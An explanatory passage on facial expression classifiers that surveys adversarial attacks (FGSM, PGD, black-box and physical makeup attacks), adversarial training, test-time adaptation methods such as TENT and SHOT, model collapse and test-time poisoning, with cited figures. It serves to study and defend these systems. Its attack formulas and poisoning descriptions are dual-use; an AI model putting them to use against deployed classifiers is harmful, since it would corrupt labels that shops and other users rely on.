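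A system could also report separately whether a person is present and which expression the picture resembles. People do something similar when they laugh at a socket that seems to grin but don't mistake it for a person. In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) treat pareidolia as one case of a broader distinction between real objects and look-alikes, and ask whether CLIP can detect the resemblance and still distinguish a look-alike from the real object. Chen and colleagues point out that when a model can only output a single category word, that word has to combine both judgments.

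Researchers could use Hamilton and colleagues' collection for a first test of expression classifiers. The annotator labelled each illusory face as neutral, happy, sad, surprised, angry, disgusted, scared or "other", and the first seven correspond to the usual expression labels. Researchers could crop the pictures to the annotated boxes, run an ordinary classifier on them and compare its labels with the annotator's. They would need several more annotators, because one person's choice is a weak standard even for real faces. They would also have to allow for the number of happy faces, since a program that labelled every object happy would agree with the annotator 31% of the time.

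## How far can deliberately altered faces lower accuracy, and does adversarial training help?

Adversarial examples are images altered deliberately to mislead a classifier. The alteration can be too small to see and still lower accuracy more than switching to another dataset does.

### Searching for the worst small change

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a photograph. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the photograph to raise the loss. If x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and δ(i) the change in the brightness of pixel i, the attacker tries to solve

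maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δ(i)| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε keeps the picture looking the same. A common choice is 8 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Some researchers instead limit the overall length of the change, √Σδ(i)², which lets a few pixels change a lot if the others barely change. The limit doesn't have to apply to pixels. *epsilon-Mesh Attack* (2024), which targets expression classifiers for three-dimensional scans, moves points along the surface of the scanned face.

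An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient, ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall as each pixel became brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the direction for each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

This single step can miss the worst change, because the gradient itself changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. As *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes it, PGD starts from a random point within the limit and returns to the permitted range after every step:

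x(t+1) = clip[x(t) + a · sign(∇L(x(t), y))]

Here a is the step size, and "clip" pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

An attacker can also steer the model towards a chosen label by lowering the loss for that label. *AdaptaFace* (2026) uses this method to help users, adding small changes to each video frame so that a facial-gesture recogniser gives the intended output. It takes only a few steps per frame so that it can keep up with live video.

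### Why tiny changes add up

Consider a hypothetical classifier that takes a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels and scores two labels, happy and angry. The difference between the scores is a weighted sum of the 4,096 pixel values, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. For one smiling face, the happy score is 3 higher than the angry score, which softmax converts to a 95% probability of happy.

An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by one brightness level out of 255 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, a difference few people would notice. Each change lowers the gap by 0.001, so all 4,096 together lower it by about 4.1, to −1.1. The classifier then classifies the face as angry with 75% confidence.

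For any weighted sum, the largest fall in the gap is

ε · Σ |w(i)|

This total grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays the same size.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by one level at random, the gap typically changes by 0.001 × √4,096, or 0.064. The designed change shifts the gap 64 times as much, so a classifier that is accurate on noisy camera images may still fail on deliberately altered ones.

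Real networks are more complex than a single weighted sum, but the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues studied reduce to one within each region of inputs, so the example is a reasonable guide to very small changes.

### What an attacker needs to know

An attacker with full access to a model's weights can compute the exact gradient. *Point Adversarial Self Mining* (2020), a paper on expression recognition, describes two other methods for attackers who lack that access.

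One method is to query the model with slightly different versions of a picture and compare the answers to estimate which changes raise the loss. This takes many queries, so an operator can make it harder by limiting their number, hiding the scores or watching for long runs of nearly identical images.

The other method is to compute the alteration on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. It often does, probably because networks trained on similar faces rely on similar cues. The attacker doesn't need to contact the target while preparing the image, so limiting queries doesn't protect against this. AdaptaFace also computes its changes on a substitute model.

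### Attacks on expression classifiers

In *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three leading expression classifiers and their own, EmoDC, on deliberately altered images from the RAF-DB test set. None of the four had been trained on altered images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | Square attack, 50 queries | Pixle | APGD, full access |
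|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 92.0 | 69.6 | 38.6 | 16.5 |
| POSTER | 92.1 | 71.2 | 69.8 | 33.8 |
| POSTER++ | 92.2 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 26.1 |
| EmoDC | 89.2 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 72.3 |

APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, lowered the accuracy of the three leading classifiers by 58 to 76 percentage points. Dong and colleagues limited the length of the change to 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that averages about a third of one level in 255 per colour value. Random noise about 30 times as strong lowered POSTER++'s accuracy by only 2.5 points, which fits the linear example.

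Saving the picture in an ordinary file would remove part of such a faint change, because the file stores only whole brightness levels. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for identity recognition, includes two defences based on this principle, which compress the image or reduce its number of brightness levels before the network receives it.

An attacker without full access to the classifier can also lower its accuracy considerably. The Square attack changes square patches of an image at random and keeps the changes that help mislead the classifier. After 50 queries per image, it lowered the accuracy of the three leading classifiers by about 21 percentage points. Dong and colleagues don't report how large its changes could be, so comparing it with APGD doesn't isolate how much full access helps an attacker.

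Pixle rearranges pixels within the picture. APViT's accuracy under this attack, 38.62%, looks suspicious because it is exactly the share of happy faces in the RAF-DB test set (1,185 of 3,068). The model may have labelled every altered face happy. A successful attack should have caused errors on the happy faces as well, so the figure could reflect a fault in the set-up.

The Queen's University thesis *SRED*, on driver monitoring, tested how well attacks transfer between networks. On the KDEF dataset, the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, fell from 74.11% to 7.77%. Random guessing among seven labels would score about 14%, so the altered images were pushing the network away from the right answer rather than making its answers random.

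This result has limited implications for cars because KDEF contains studio portraits of posed expressions, not pictures of drivers. The attack also came from a network trained similarly to the target, which the thesis describes as a particularly damaging combination, so an attacker who knew less about the target might do worse. The abstract describes such alterations as imperceptible but doesn't give their size.

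Even visible changes can go unnoticed. In *Lie to Me*, Baia, Biondi and colleagues (2022) attacked an expression classifier with combinations of photo filters modelled on Instagram's, which alter contrast, colour and brightness. They presented the method as a way for people to protect their privacy. The classifier was a MobileNetV2 trained on AffectNet with eight labels, and the attack used only its outputs.

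For each photograph, a search procedure tried many sequences of filters and kept those that changed the label while preserving the structure of the image. It succeeded on 91.25% of the photographs with three filters, 93.75% with four and 96.25% with five. The procedure set no fixed limit on how far a pixel could change.

These percentages come from only 80 photographs, ten for each label, all of which the model had classified correctly beforehand. Accuracy on them therefore fell from 100% to between 3.75% and 8.75%, and the difference between three filters and five is four photographs. The model labelled more than half of the surprised faces "fear", and AffectNet's annotators also often confused surprise with fear.

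Baia and colleagues did not report how the classifier did with randomly chosen filters. Some of the errors might have occurred without a search for filters that fool the classifier, because heavy changes of colour and contrast are themselves unfamiliar inputs. They also did not ask people whether the filtered faces looked natural and still showed the same expression. The study is good evidence that an outsider can find a filter that changes the label for most photographs, but weak evidence about the effect of everyday filters.

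### Printed glasses and designed makeup

A person in front of a camera can't change individual pixels, so a physical attack has to still work after it is printed or painted, and when the light changes or the head moves. The best-known tests are of identity recognition, not expression recognition.

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a 2016 experiment by Sharif and colleagues with printed glasses frames. They optimised the frames' colours against digital photographs, then printed the most effective designs and had people wear them. The network identified one wearer as the film star Milla Jovovich.

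*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* tested the identity-recognition model ArcFace on 20 participants, using two cameras and varied angles and lighting. The system recognised them in fewer than half of video frames even when they wore no makeup, in about a third with ordinary makeup applied at random, and in only 1.22% with makeup designed by an algorithm. Most of the drop therefore came from the design rather than from wearing makeup.

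These rates can't be converted into a loss of accuracy for an expression classifier. An identity system fails to recognise someone as soon as the match with the stored photograph drops below a threshold, but an expression classifier always returns a label, so an attacker has to make a wrong label score higher than the right one. The painted design would also have to keep working while the face moved, since a smile stretches the paint on the cheeks.

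### Adversarial training

The main defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. RobFR describes the standard version as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of [maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δ(i)| ≤ ε]

For each training photograph, the inner part, the attack, runs PGD against the current weights to find a harmful change within the limit. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph, which keeps its original label. The two alternate until the weights converge.

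In the linear example, the inner problem has an exact answer, because the worst change always lowers the gap by ε · Σ|w(i)|. Adversarial training therefore favors weights whose total size is small compared with the gap they produce. Suppose the model learns weights of ±0.005 for 400 pixels around the mouth and zero for all other pixels. An attack that changes each pixel by at most one brightness level can now lower the gap by no more than 400 × 0.005, or 2. If the gap for the smiling face is 2.5, the model classifies it as happy with 92% confidence before the attack, slightly less than the original model, and with 62% confidence afterwards.

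The example also suggests why adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered faces. The faint cues that the model stops using may have been fragile, but if they helped it distinguish fear from surprise, it will make more mistakes without them.

PGD makes this training expensive. With ten attack steps, each photograph needs about eleven rounds of computation instead of one. An older and cheaper method uses FGSM and mixes the losses on the original and altered images, as *DARD* (2025) explains:

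loss = α · L(x, y) + (1 − α) · L(x′, y)

The usual value of α is 0.5, which gives both versions equal weight. A network trained on FGSM alone can learn to resist little besides that single step. On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness describes this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about 0%. Adding random noise before the single step can help prevent it.

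Adversarial training is well known to reduce accuracy on ordinary images in general image classification. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the loss as significant and cites the 2018 work by Madry and colleagues that introduced PGD training. On CIFAR-10, their larger network scored about 95% on ordinary images and 4% under PGD attack after standard training, compared with about 87% and 46% after adversarial training.

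If every error matters equally, that exchange is worthwhile only when more than about one image in six is an attack, because 8 / (8 + 42) = 0.16. Most expression classifiers probably face far fewer attacks. A system that screens people for security might still need the defence, because a single successful attack could matter more than many ordinary mistakes.

Later methods try to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. One stops each attack during training soon after it changes the model's prediction, so the model doesn't have to learn from extreme cases. Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training gives some training images more weight than others, and its reported results show greater robustness with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. These results also come from general image classification. The loss could be larger for facial expressions, since small details can separate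 one from another.

There is little direct evidence on adversarial attacks against expression classifiers. Agustin, Purwidiantoro and Rahmadi (2024), in *Deep Learning for Robust Facial Expression Recognition*, describe research on such attacks as limited. They trained MobileNetV2 and a combination of three networks on CK+, a collection of posed expressions, together with altered copies of its images. They report 98.81% accuracy and greater resistance to attack with no loss of performance.

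That claim needs a harder test. Agustin and colleagues made some of the altered copies using FGSM with a limit of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels in 255, and others by changing one random pixel. They retested the models with the same two methods and did not use PGD, so their results wouldn't reveal catastrophic overfitting. They also computed the altered images once and stored them. This saves time, but the model never trained against attacks on its updated weights, which the min-max version requires it to do.

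The ordinary accuracy is also hard to interpret. Agustin and colleagues' label counts for CK+ add up to 981 images of 123 people, and they split the images at random, so the same people must have appeared in both training and testing. This overlap tends to raise the score.

EmoDC offers a different kind of defence, because it doesn't compute one score per label in the usual way. It adds random noise to a compressed version of the face and asks a network to predict that noise, once for each label. It then picks the label with the smallest average error:

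label = the k that minimises the average of |predicted noise given k − actual noise|²

A description such as "happy" helps the network predict the noise if the description fits the face. During training, Dong and colleagues widened the gap between the prediction errors for right and wrong labels. EmoDC kept 72% accuracy under the APGD attack, but it was about 3 points less accurate than POSTER++ on unaltered faces.

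This result is promising but not conclusive. Any single attack gives only an upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack might lower it further. Dong and colleagues mention no attack designed specifically for EmoDC, and general-purpose attacks can fail against an unusual design where an adapted attack might succeed. EmoDC is also slower, taking 29.5 milliseconds per image compared with 5.2 for POSTER++.

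### Why the protection does not extend to face paint

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when a training photograph is changed slightly. Face paint changes the image far more than that. If white paint raises the brightness of a cheek from 150 to 240, each affected pixel changes by 90 levels, or 11 times a limit of 8 levels. If the paint covers a fifth of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the Euclidean length of the change is about 61 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, compared with the 0.5 that Dong and colleagues allowed. A model could resist every change within its limit and still give any answer for the painted face.

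A faint alteration also leaves the real mouth visible, so the image still contains the evidence for the correct label, which thick paint can hide.

On RAF-DB, a classifier's robustness to one kind of change was a poor guide to its robustness to another. Under the strongest random noise that Dong and colleagues tried, APViT scored 71% and POSTER++ 36%. Under the strongest blur, APViT scored 39% and POSTER++ 78%. APViT was the best of the three leading classifiers on noise but the worst under APGD. EmoDC resisted both noise and APGD far better than the others, but on the most blurred faces it scored 76.5%, slightly below POSTER and POSTER++.

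*AdvFAS* (2023) studies face anti-spoofing, the task of telling a live face from a photograph or mask. It tests faint pixel changes separately from attacks that cover part of the image with a designed patch. Training on patched images made the models very good at recognising them but sharply reduced accuracy on clean images.

A patch resembles face paint more than faint noise does, because it makes a large change in a limited area, but it needn't look anything like a painted smile. A developer who wants an expression classifier to cope with face paint would do better to train and test it on photographs of painted faces with known expressions.

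## When does repeated exposure to unfamiliar inputs change the model itself?

A frozen classifier gives the same answer for an ordinary smile before and after it processes a thousand painted faces. But in test-time adaptation (TTA), a deployed model updates itself from the unlabelled images it receives. It may re-estimate its internal statistics, adjust some weights to make its predictions more confident, or train on those predictions as if they were correct. An operator can also store the images and retrain the model on them later.

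### Re-estimated statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values in each channel (one of the maps that a layer produces) within a standard range. For a value x, called an activation, the layer computes

output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ from the current batch, the group of images processed together, and keeps a running average of each. After training, a frozen model uses these stored averages.

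Some adapting models keep updating the averages after release. Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SoTTA*, give the rule as

μ(t) = (1 − m) · μ(t − 1) + m · μ(batch)

with the same form for the variance, σ². The update weight m sets how quickly old values fade.

A channel might have a stored mean of 0, a variance fixed at 1 and an update weight of 0.1. If unfamiliar images then arrive whose activations in this channel average 3, the stored mean after n updates is 3 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 0.3 after one update, 1.03 after four and about 1.95 after ten. An ordinary face with an activation of 1 kept that value after normalisation before the unfamiliar images arrived. After ten updates, its normalised value is 1 − 1.95, or about −0.95. If the layer adds no offset (β = 0), the ReLU that follows replaces −0.95 with zero, and later layers no longer receive the feature the channel had detected, such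 as the corner of a mouth.

In a real layer the variance changes too, which alters the size of the result but not its sign. The ReLU would therefore still set it to zero, unless a positive β were large enough to raise it above zero. This can happen even when only some of the images are unfamiliar. If the ordinary activations average 0 and a third of the images are unfamiliar, the stored mean settles at about 1, and any larger share pushes this activation below zero.

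This kind of damage goes away if the model receives ordinary faces again. Each update then shrinks the stored mean by a tenth, so the activation of 1 becomes positive again after seven updates, and the mean drops below 0.1 after 29.

*AcTTA* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) reports that useful activations can fall below zero and disappear when a model applies statistics stored from training to images that differ from the training images. Re-estimating the statistics from new images is meant to fix this, and it helps as long as those images resemble the ones the model has to classify.

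Other systems recalculate μ and σ from each batch and store nothing. A painted face can then distort the scores of an ordinary face in the same batch, but not in the next one. Most transformers use layer normalisation, which normalises each image separately, so the example does not apply to them.

A model can also adapt by accident. In common software libraries, batch-normalisation layers keep updating their running averages until the developer switches the network from training mode to evaluation mode. If the developer forgets to do this, the deployed model will change with its inputs.

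### TENT: making predictions more confident

The best-known TTA method, TENT, also adjusts γ and β. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, measure the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy,

H = −Σ q(k) · ln q(k)

where q(k) is the share given to label k. Entropy is 0 when one label has the whole share and ln 7, or about 1.95, when seven labels share equally. After each batch, TENT takes one step that lowers the average entropy:

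γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. TENT discards the statistics stored during training and uses those of the current batch. *MixTTA* (2026) notes that the same update works on layer normalisation, so TENT can adapt transformers too. Because the step comes after the prediction, each batch's update affects only later batches.

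Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions tend to be right more often. On CIFAR-10-C, an artificially corrupted version of CIFAR-10, TENT cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Re-estimating the statistics alone cut it to 17.3%. But when they trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, TENT raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%, probably because a network that is wrong on seven images in ten has too few correct predictions to reinforce.

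The slope of the entropy shows what happens to one wrong prediction. For a label's raw score z(k), it is

∂H/∂z(k) = −q(k) · [ln q(k) + H]

A step that lowers the entropy H therefore raises the scores of labels with a share above e^(−H) and lowers all the others. In the invented example of an actor with a relaxed face and a painted smile, happy had 62% and the correct label, neutral, had 23%. The entropy of that prediction is 1.17, so the threshold is 31%, and the step raises the score for happy and lowers the scores for neutral and every other label.

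TENT cannot adjust the model's scores for painted faces alone, because every image passes through the same scale and shift parameters, γ and β. If each batch of painted faces raised the happy score by 0.05 relative to the neutral score on all images, an ordinary neutral face whose neutral score was initially 1 higher than its happy score would be labeled "happy" after 21 batches.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the most likely label. Their method, TENT, counters this by fitting shared parameters to a whole batch. But a network that labels every image "happy" with complete certainty also produces predictions with zero entropy, so TENT's loss does not rule this out.

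### SHOT and CoTTA: learning from pseudo-labels

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, introduced a method called SHOT that does penalise it. SHOT keeps the final layer fixed and retrains the rest of the network, called the encoder, on the loss

loss = mean[H(q)] − H(mean q) + b · mean[−ln q(ŷ)]

The first term rewards confident predictions. The second rewards variety, since H(mean q) is highest when the predicted labels are equally common across the images. The third uses the model's own guess, the pseudo-label ŷ, as the correct answer, and b sets the term's weight.

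The obvious pseudo-label is the top prediction, but Liang and colleagues point out how easily that goes wrong. If an image belongs to the second of five classes and the model gives the classes 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, training would push the first share towards 1. SHOT instead calculates an average position for each label,

c(k) = Σ q(k) · g(x) / Σ q(k)

where g(x) is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for image x and the sums run over the images. Each image then takes the label of the nearest average. This corrects some errors among images that do belong to one of the classes. A car front, though, also has a nearest average, so it gets an expression as its pseudo-label and the encoder trains on it.

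CoTTA, a later method for long streams, keeps two copies of the network. The "teacher" labels several altered versions of each image and averages the results, and the "student" trains to match that average. The teacher then moves slightly towards the student:

teacher weights ← r · teacher weights + (1 − r) · student weights

with r close to 1. CoTTA also returns a random selection of the student's weights to their original values after each step, to limit how far the network can drift.

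### Retraining on stored images

The same problem develops more slowly when an operator retrains a classifier on the images it has received. If the stored labels are the model's own predictions, a thousand relaxed faces with painted smiles become a thousand training examples that label a relaxed face as happy. Having people correct the labels first removes this error, but the loss function still measures accuracy only on the new images, so retraining can change the weights in ways that reduce accuracy on the old task. Researchers call a severe drop of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Selitskiy's brief retraining on BookClub images, which lowered expression accuracy, may be a mild example.

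Kim and colleagues measured forgetting directly during TTA, rather than retraining, on general image classification. They ran a network through 15 corruptions of the CIFAR-100 object images in sequence, and after each one tested it on the kind of images it had been trained on. TENT's error rate on those images was 26.65% after the first corruption, 33.67% after the tenth and 48.40% after the last. The error rate of a version that only re-estimated the network's statistics stayed between 27% and 28% throughout, so the loss came from TENT's accumulated changes to γ and β. CoTTA's error rate was already 34% after the first corruption and barely changed after that.

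An operator who tracked errors only on the incoming images could have missed most of this. TENT's error rate on the corrupted images averaged 40.87% over the 15 corruptions, lower than the frozen network's 46.75%. TENT fell clearly behind only near the end of the stream, and on the last corruption its error rate was 57.28%, compared with 42.43% for the frozen network.

The settings matter as much as the method. In another test with the same kind of network, Kim and colleagues varied TENT's learning rate and batch size. With a learning rate of 0.001, TENT's error rate on corrupted images was 35% in batches of 128 and 88% in batches of four. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased the error rate in batches of 128 to 52%.

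### Adaptation on facial expressions

Turnbull and colleagues provide the main evidence on expression classifiers. Without adaptation, their models trained on AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus had lost an average of 18 points of accuracy on a new collection. They then let eight TTA methods update these models during the test, once per batch of 16 images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model left frozen. T3A, the third method listed, does not change the encoder. It classifies each face by its similarity to a stored prototype for each label, and refines the prototypes with faces it has labelled confidently.

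| Trained on | Tested on | TENT | SHOT | T3A | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | AffectNet | −0.03 | −2.57 | −1.11 | −6.49 |
| RAF-DB | AffectNet | −0.49 | +6.99 | −0.35 | −4.35 |
| FERPlus | AffectNet | −2.09 | +11.34 | +1.37 | −1.80 |
| AffectNet | RAF-DB | +2.67 | −1.66 | +2.12 | −5.60 |
| RAF-DB | RAF-DB | −0.14 | −23.15 | −1.02 | −1.47 |
| FERPlus | RAF-DB | −0.58 | −13.91 | −1.17 | −7.30 |
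| AffectNet | FERPlus | +1.33 | −0.31 | +7.54 | −1.18 |
| RAF-DB | FERPlus | +0.37 | −14.25 | +1.10 | −3.47 |
| FERPlus | FERPlus | +0.14 | −17.52 | −1.58 | −5.36 |

SHOT produced both the largest gain and the largest losses. It raised the FERPlus-trained model's accuracy by 11.34 points on AffectNet but lowered it by 13.91 points on RAF-DB. It also lowered the RAF-DB-trained model's accuracy on RAF-DB test faces from 92.87% to 69.72%, even though the model had been trained on faces from the same dataset.

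CoTTA lowered accuracy in every row of the table and in three further tests where Turnbull and colleagues trained a model on two collections at once. They suggest that CoTTA's accumulated updates overfit to noisy batches. TENT had small effects, with an average gain of 0.2 points over the six changes of collection. The table omits SAR, which did about as well as TENT, and EATA, NOTE and RoTTA, which changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction.

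Turnbull and colleagues conclude that SHOT works best when the new collection has noisy labels, as AffectNet does. Another possible explanation is the mix of expressions in the test sets. SHOT's variety term pushes the model to use all seven labels equally often, which suits AffectNet's balanced test set. RAF-DB's test set is about 39% happy and 22% neutral. A model that used each label for exactly one face in seven would mislabel happy faces making up at least 24% of the set and neutral faces making up another 8%, so its accuracy could not exceed 68%. With SHOT, the four models tested on RAF-DB scored between 67% and 71%, although their frozen scores ranged from 72% to 93%. The SHOT scores are close enough to 68% to make the variety term a likely cause of the drop, but confirming this would require a test on a balanced sample of RAF-DB.

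The set-up may also have put SHOT at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues designed it to adapt to a whole unlabelled dataset at once, but a batch of 16 faces holds only two or three per label. All eight methods used the same learning rate, 0.001, even though SHOT and CoTTA change far more weights than TENT.

These streams contained only real faces with expression labels, not objects or images chosen by an attacker. The scores measure accuracy during adaptation. Turnbull and colleagues did not retest the adapted models on their original collections, so the table does not show how much lasting damage there was.

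### Streams that contain irrelevant images

Gong and colleagues studied general image classification on streams in which half the images had no correct label. This is the closest published parallel to a camera that keeps sending car fronts to an expression classifier. They mixed CIFAR-10-C images with an equal number of irrelevant ones, which were objects from CIFAR-100, handwritten digits or random noise, and measured accuracy only on the CIFAR-10-C images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

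| Method | No irrelevant images | Other objects | Digits | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Re-estimated statistics only | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
| TENT | 81.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 52.1 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 54.8 |

The frozen network's accuracy never changed. When the stream included other objects or digits, the adapting networks lost part of their advantage but still did much better than the frozen one. Random noise made all three adapting networks do worse than the frozen one.

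Some of that harm would not have lasted. The method in the second row uses only the current batch's statistics, so its losses come from irrelevant images in the batch and end with that batch. TENT processes the same batches but also changes γ and β. It lost 5 points more than the second-row method with other objects, 7 more with digits and 5 more with noise. These differences roughly estimate the harm from the changed parameters. They are averages over the stream, so the harm may have been greater by the end.

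Gong and colleagues also measured how strongly the noise images affected the updates to TENT's parameters. This effect shrank quickly as the network adapted to the noise, while accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C images fell. The network had in effect been trained to make confident predictions on noise. When they varied the number of noise images from half to twice the number of ordinary images, accuracy was generally lower with more noise.

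A harder task left less margin. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 labels, the frozen network scored 33.2%. TENT raised this to 59.5% with no irrelevant images, 46.4% when other objects made up half the stream and 40.0% with digits, but scored only 20.0% with noise. (On the still harder ImageNet-C, TENT's published results match those for re-estimated statistics in every column, so they add nothing about the effect of changing γ and β.)

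These 2023 results cover the methods of that time. An expression classifier that receives its images from a face detector would also seldom get so many irrelevant ones, unless the detector wrongly detected the same object as a face in frame after frame.

### Model collapse

When a model trains on its own predictions, a slight overuse of one label can grow. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, define model collapse as the end of this process, when the model predicts only a few classes for all inputs. They recorded how often an adapting network called ETA used ten particular labels out of ImageNet's thousand. The network used a wide variety of labels at first, but the variety dropped abruptly, and eventually it assigned none of the ten.

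Lim and colleagues' main test stream consists of ImageNet photographs in which one corruption gradually fades into the next. At the easiest level, the frozen network classified 33.89% of the images correctly, CoTTA 17.50% and RoTTA 2.28%. EATA, an extension of TENT that skips unreliable images and keeps important parameters near their original values, reached 49.52%, so long adaptation doesn't always end in collapse. At the hardest level, the frozen network scored 1.27% and EATA 0.82%. Lim and colleagues count any score below the frozen network's as a collapse. This is looser than their own definition of collapse, because a model can become less accurate while still using many labels.

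Collapse can also occur on images without artificial corruption. Lim and colleagues ran networks through the same four kinds of pictures 20 times, using a collection with 109 labels. The SAR method's accuracy fell from 40.86% on the first pass to 33.11% on the last, close to the frozen network's 32.52%. PALM's fell from 13.86% to 1.42%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also found problems over long streams on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, two collections of natural images and artwork. These problems affected even newer methods with a CoTTA-style teacher, which should in theory prevent them.

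Lim and colleagues suggest that having only 109 labels may have made the decline start sooner. If so, an expression classifier with seven labels could be even more vulnerable, though nobody in these studies tested one over a long stream. The usual accuracy figure might also understate the problem, because a classifier that had come to label every face "happy" would still score 39% on RAF-DB, but only 14% on a balanced test set.

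A short test can miss a later collapse in accuracy. *RDumb* (2023) compared CoTTA's accuracy on two streams made from ImageNet pictures. It was declining on the shorter stream but still ended above the frozen network's, and it collapsed on the longer one.

### A stream without collapse

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for TENT. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, TENT was on average 13.29 percentage points more accurate than the frozen network. It was less accurate in only six, all mild corruptions on which the frozen network was already about 90% accurate or better. In one of the clearest of these cases, the difference was 1.14 points.

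The next experiment fed the network 256 consecutive batches of severely corrupted images without resetting it. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, 160 batches apart. TENT did slightly better the second time: its accuracy on the noise was 76.37%, up 2 points, and on the blur 86.67%, up 0.15 points. EATA and a version that only re-estimated its statistics were equally steady.

Several features of this test made collapse unlikely. Its stream was short, whereas Lim and colleagues followed some of their networks for 110,000 batches, over 400 times as long. Every image showed one of the network's ten kinds of object, so the network had no unfamiliar objects, such as digits or car fronts, to adapt to. The layers used each batch's statistics and stored none, so the drift in the worked channel could not occur.

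TENT's scores may also have risen because the second round reused the same images, which TENT had already adapted to. The version that only re-estimated its statistics scored 72.46% on the noise both times and 85.94% on the blur both times. It keeps no memory from batch to batch, so repeated images would explain the identical scores.

Guha Majumdar and Saha measured accuracy on the corrupted images in the stream but did not retest on uncorrupted images at the end. Kim and colleagues did, and found that TENT's error rate on them had risen from 27% to 48%. The two results are compatible, because a network's accuracy can hold steady on the images it is adapting to while falling on the ones it was trained on.

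## How much damage can an attacker do to a model that keeps adapting?

Suppose several shops send their camera images to one online expression classifier, which updates itself from everything it receives. Anyone who sends it suitably chosen images can change the labels that the other shops get. This attack is called test-time poisoning. The attacker usually wants to lower the model's accuracy on other people's later inputs, and doesn't care how it labels the poisoned images themselves.

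How much accuracy the model loses depends on what the attacker knows about it, how much of the image stream they control, and whether ordinary images keep arriving and help the model recover. Published experiments differ widely on all three. They also use general object-image datasets, mainly CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so none of their figures measures accuracy on facial expressions.

### Ten noisy images

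Cong, He and colleagues (2023) attacked four adaptation methods in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*. Their attacker knows which method the model uses but doesn't know the model's architecture or weights and never sees its outputs. For three of the methods, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar images and uses it to design the poisoned images.

The methods learn from different signals, so they need different kinds of poison. RPL trains on pseudo-labels with a loss that tolerates some wrong ones. Against both RPL and TENT, the attacker alters a picture until the substitute model is as uncertain as possible, so that the target model learns from little more than a guess. A third method, TTT, trains the network on a side task, working out whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and continues training on that task after release.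 The attacker looks for an alteration that makes the substitute fail at all four angles. DUA updates the stored normalisation statistics from one image at a time. Random noise is enough to disturb it, so the attacker doesn't need a substitute.

The best-known result comes from DUA. A ResNet-50 network trained on the 100 object labels of CIFAR-100 classified 76.20% of ordinary test images correctly. After it had adapted to ten noisy images, it classified 41.83% correctly. (The paper's introduction attributes this drop to TTT, but the starting accuracy belongs to the network used with DUA.)

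DUA's settings help explain why ten images were enough. The first image after release makes up about 10% of the average when it is added, and this share shrinks for later images to about 0.5%. On this schedule, ten noisy images supply about 55% of the stored statistics if they come first, but only about 5% if they follow a hundred ordinary images. The result therefore applies to attacks right after release, when the model is most vulnerable.

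TENT and RPL needed more poisoned images than TTT. With TTT, 50 poisoned images cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on heavily blurred pictures from about 62% to 31%. TENT and RPL processed images in batches of 200, and Cong and colleagues sent them 40 poisoned batches, or 8,000 images. TENT's accuracy then fell by 12.5 percentage points on foggy pictures and 15.2 on low-contrast ones, while RPL's fell by 7.7 and 10.1.

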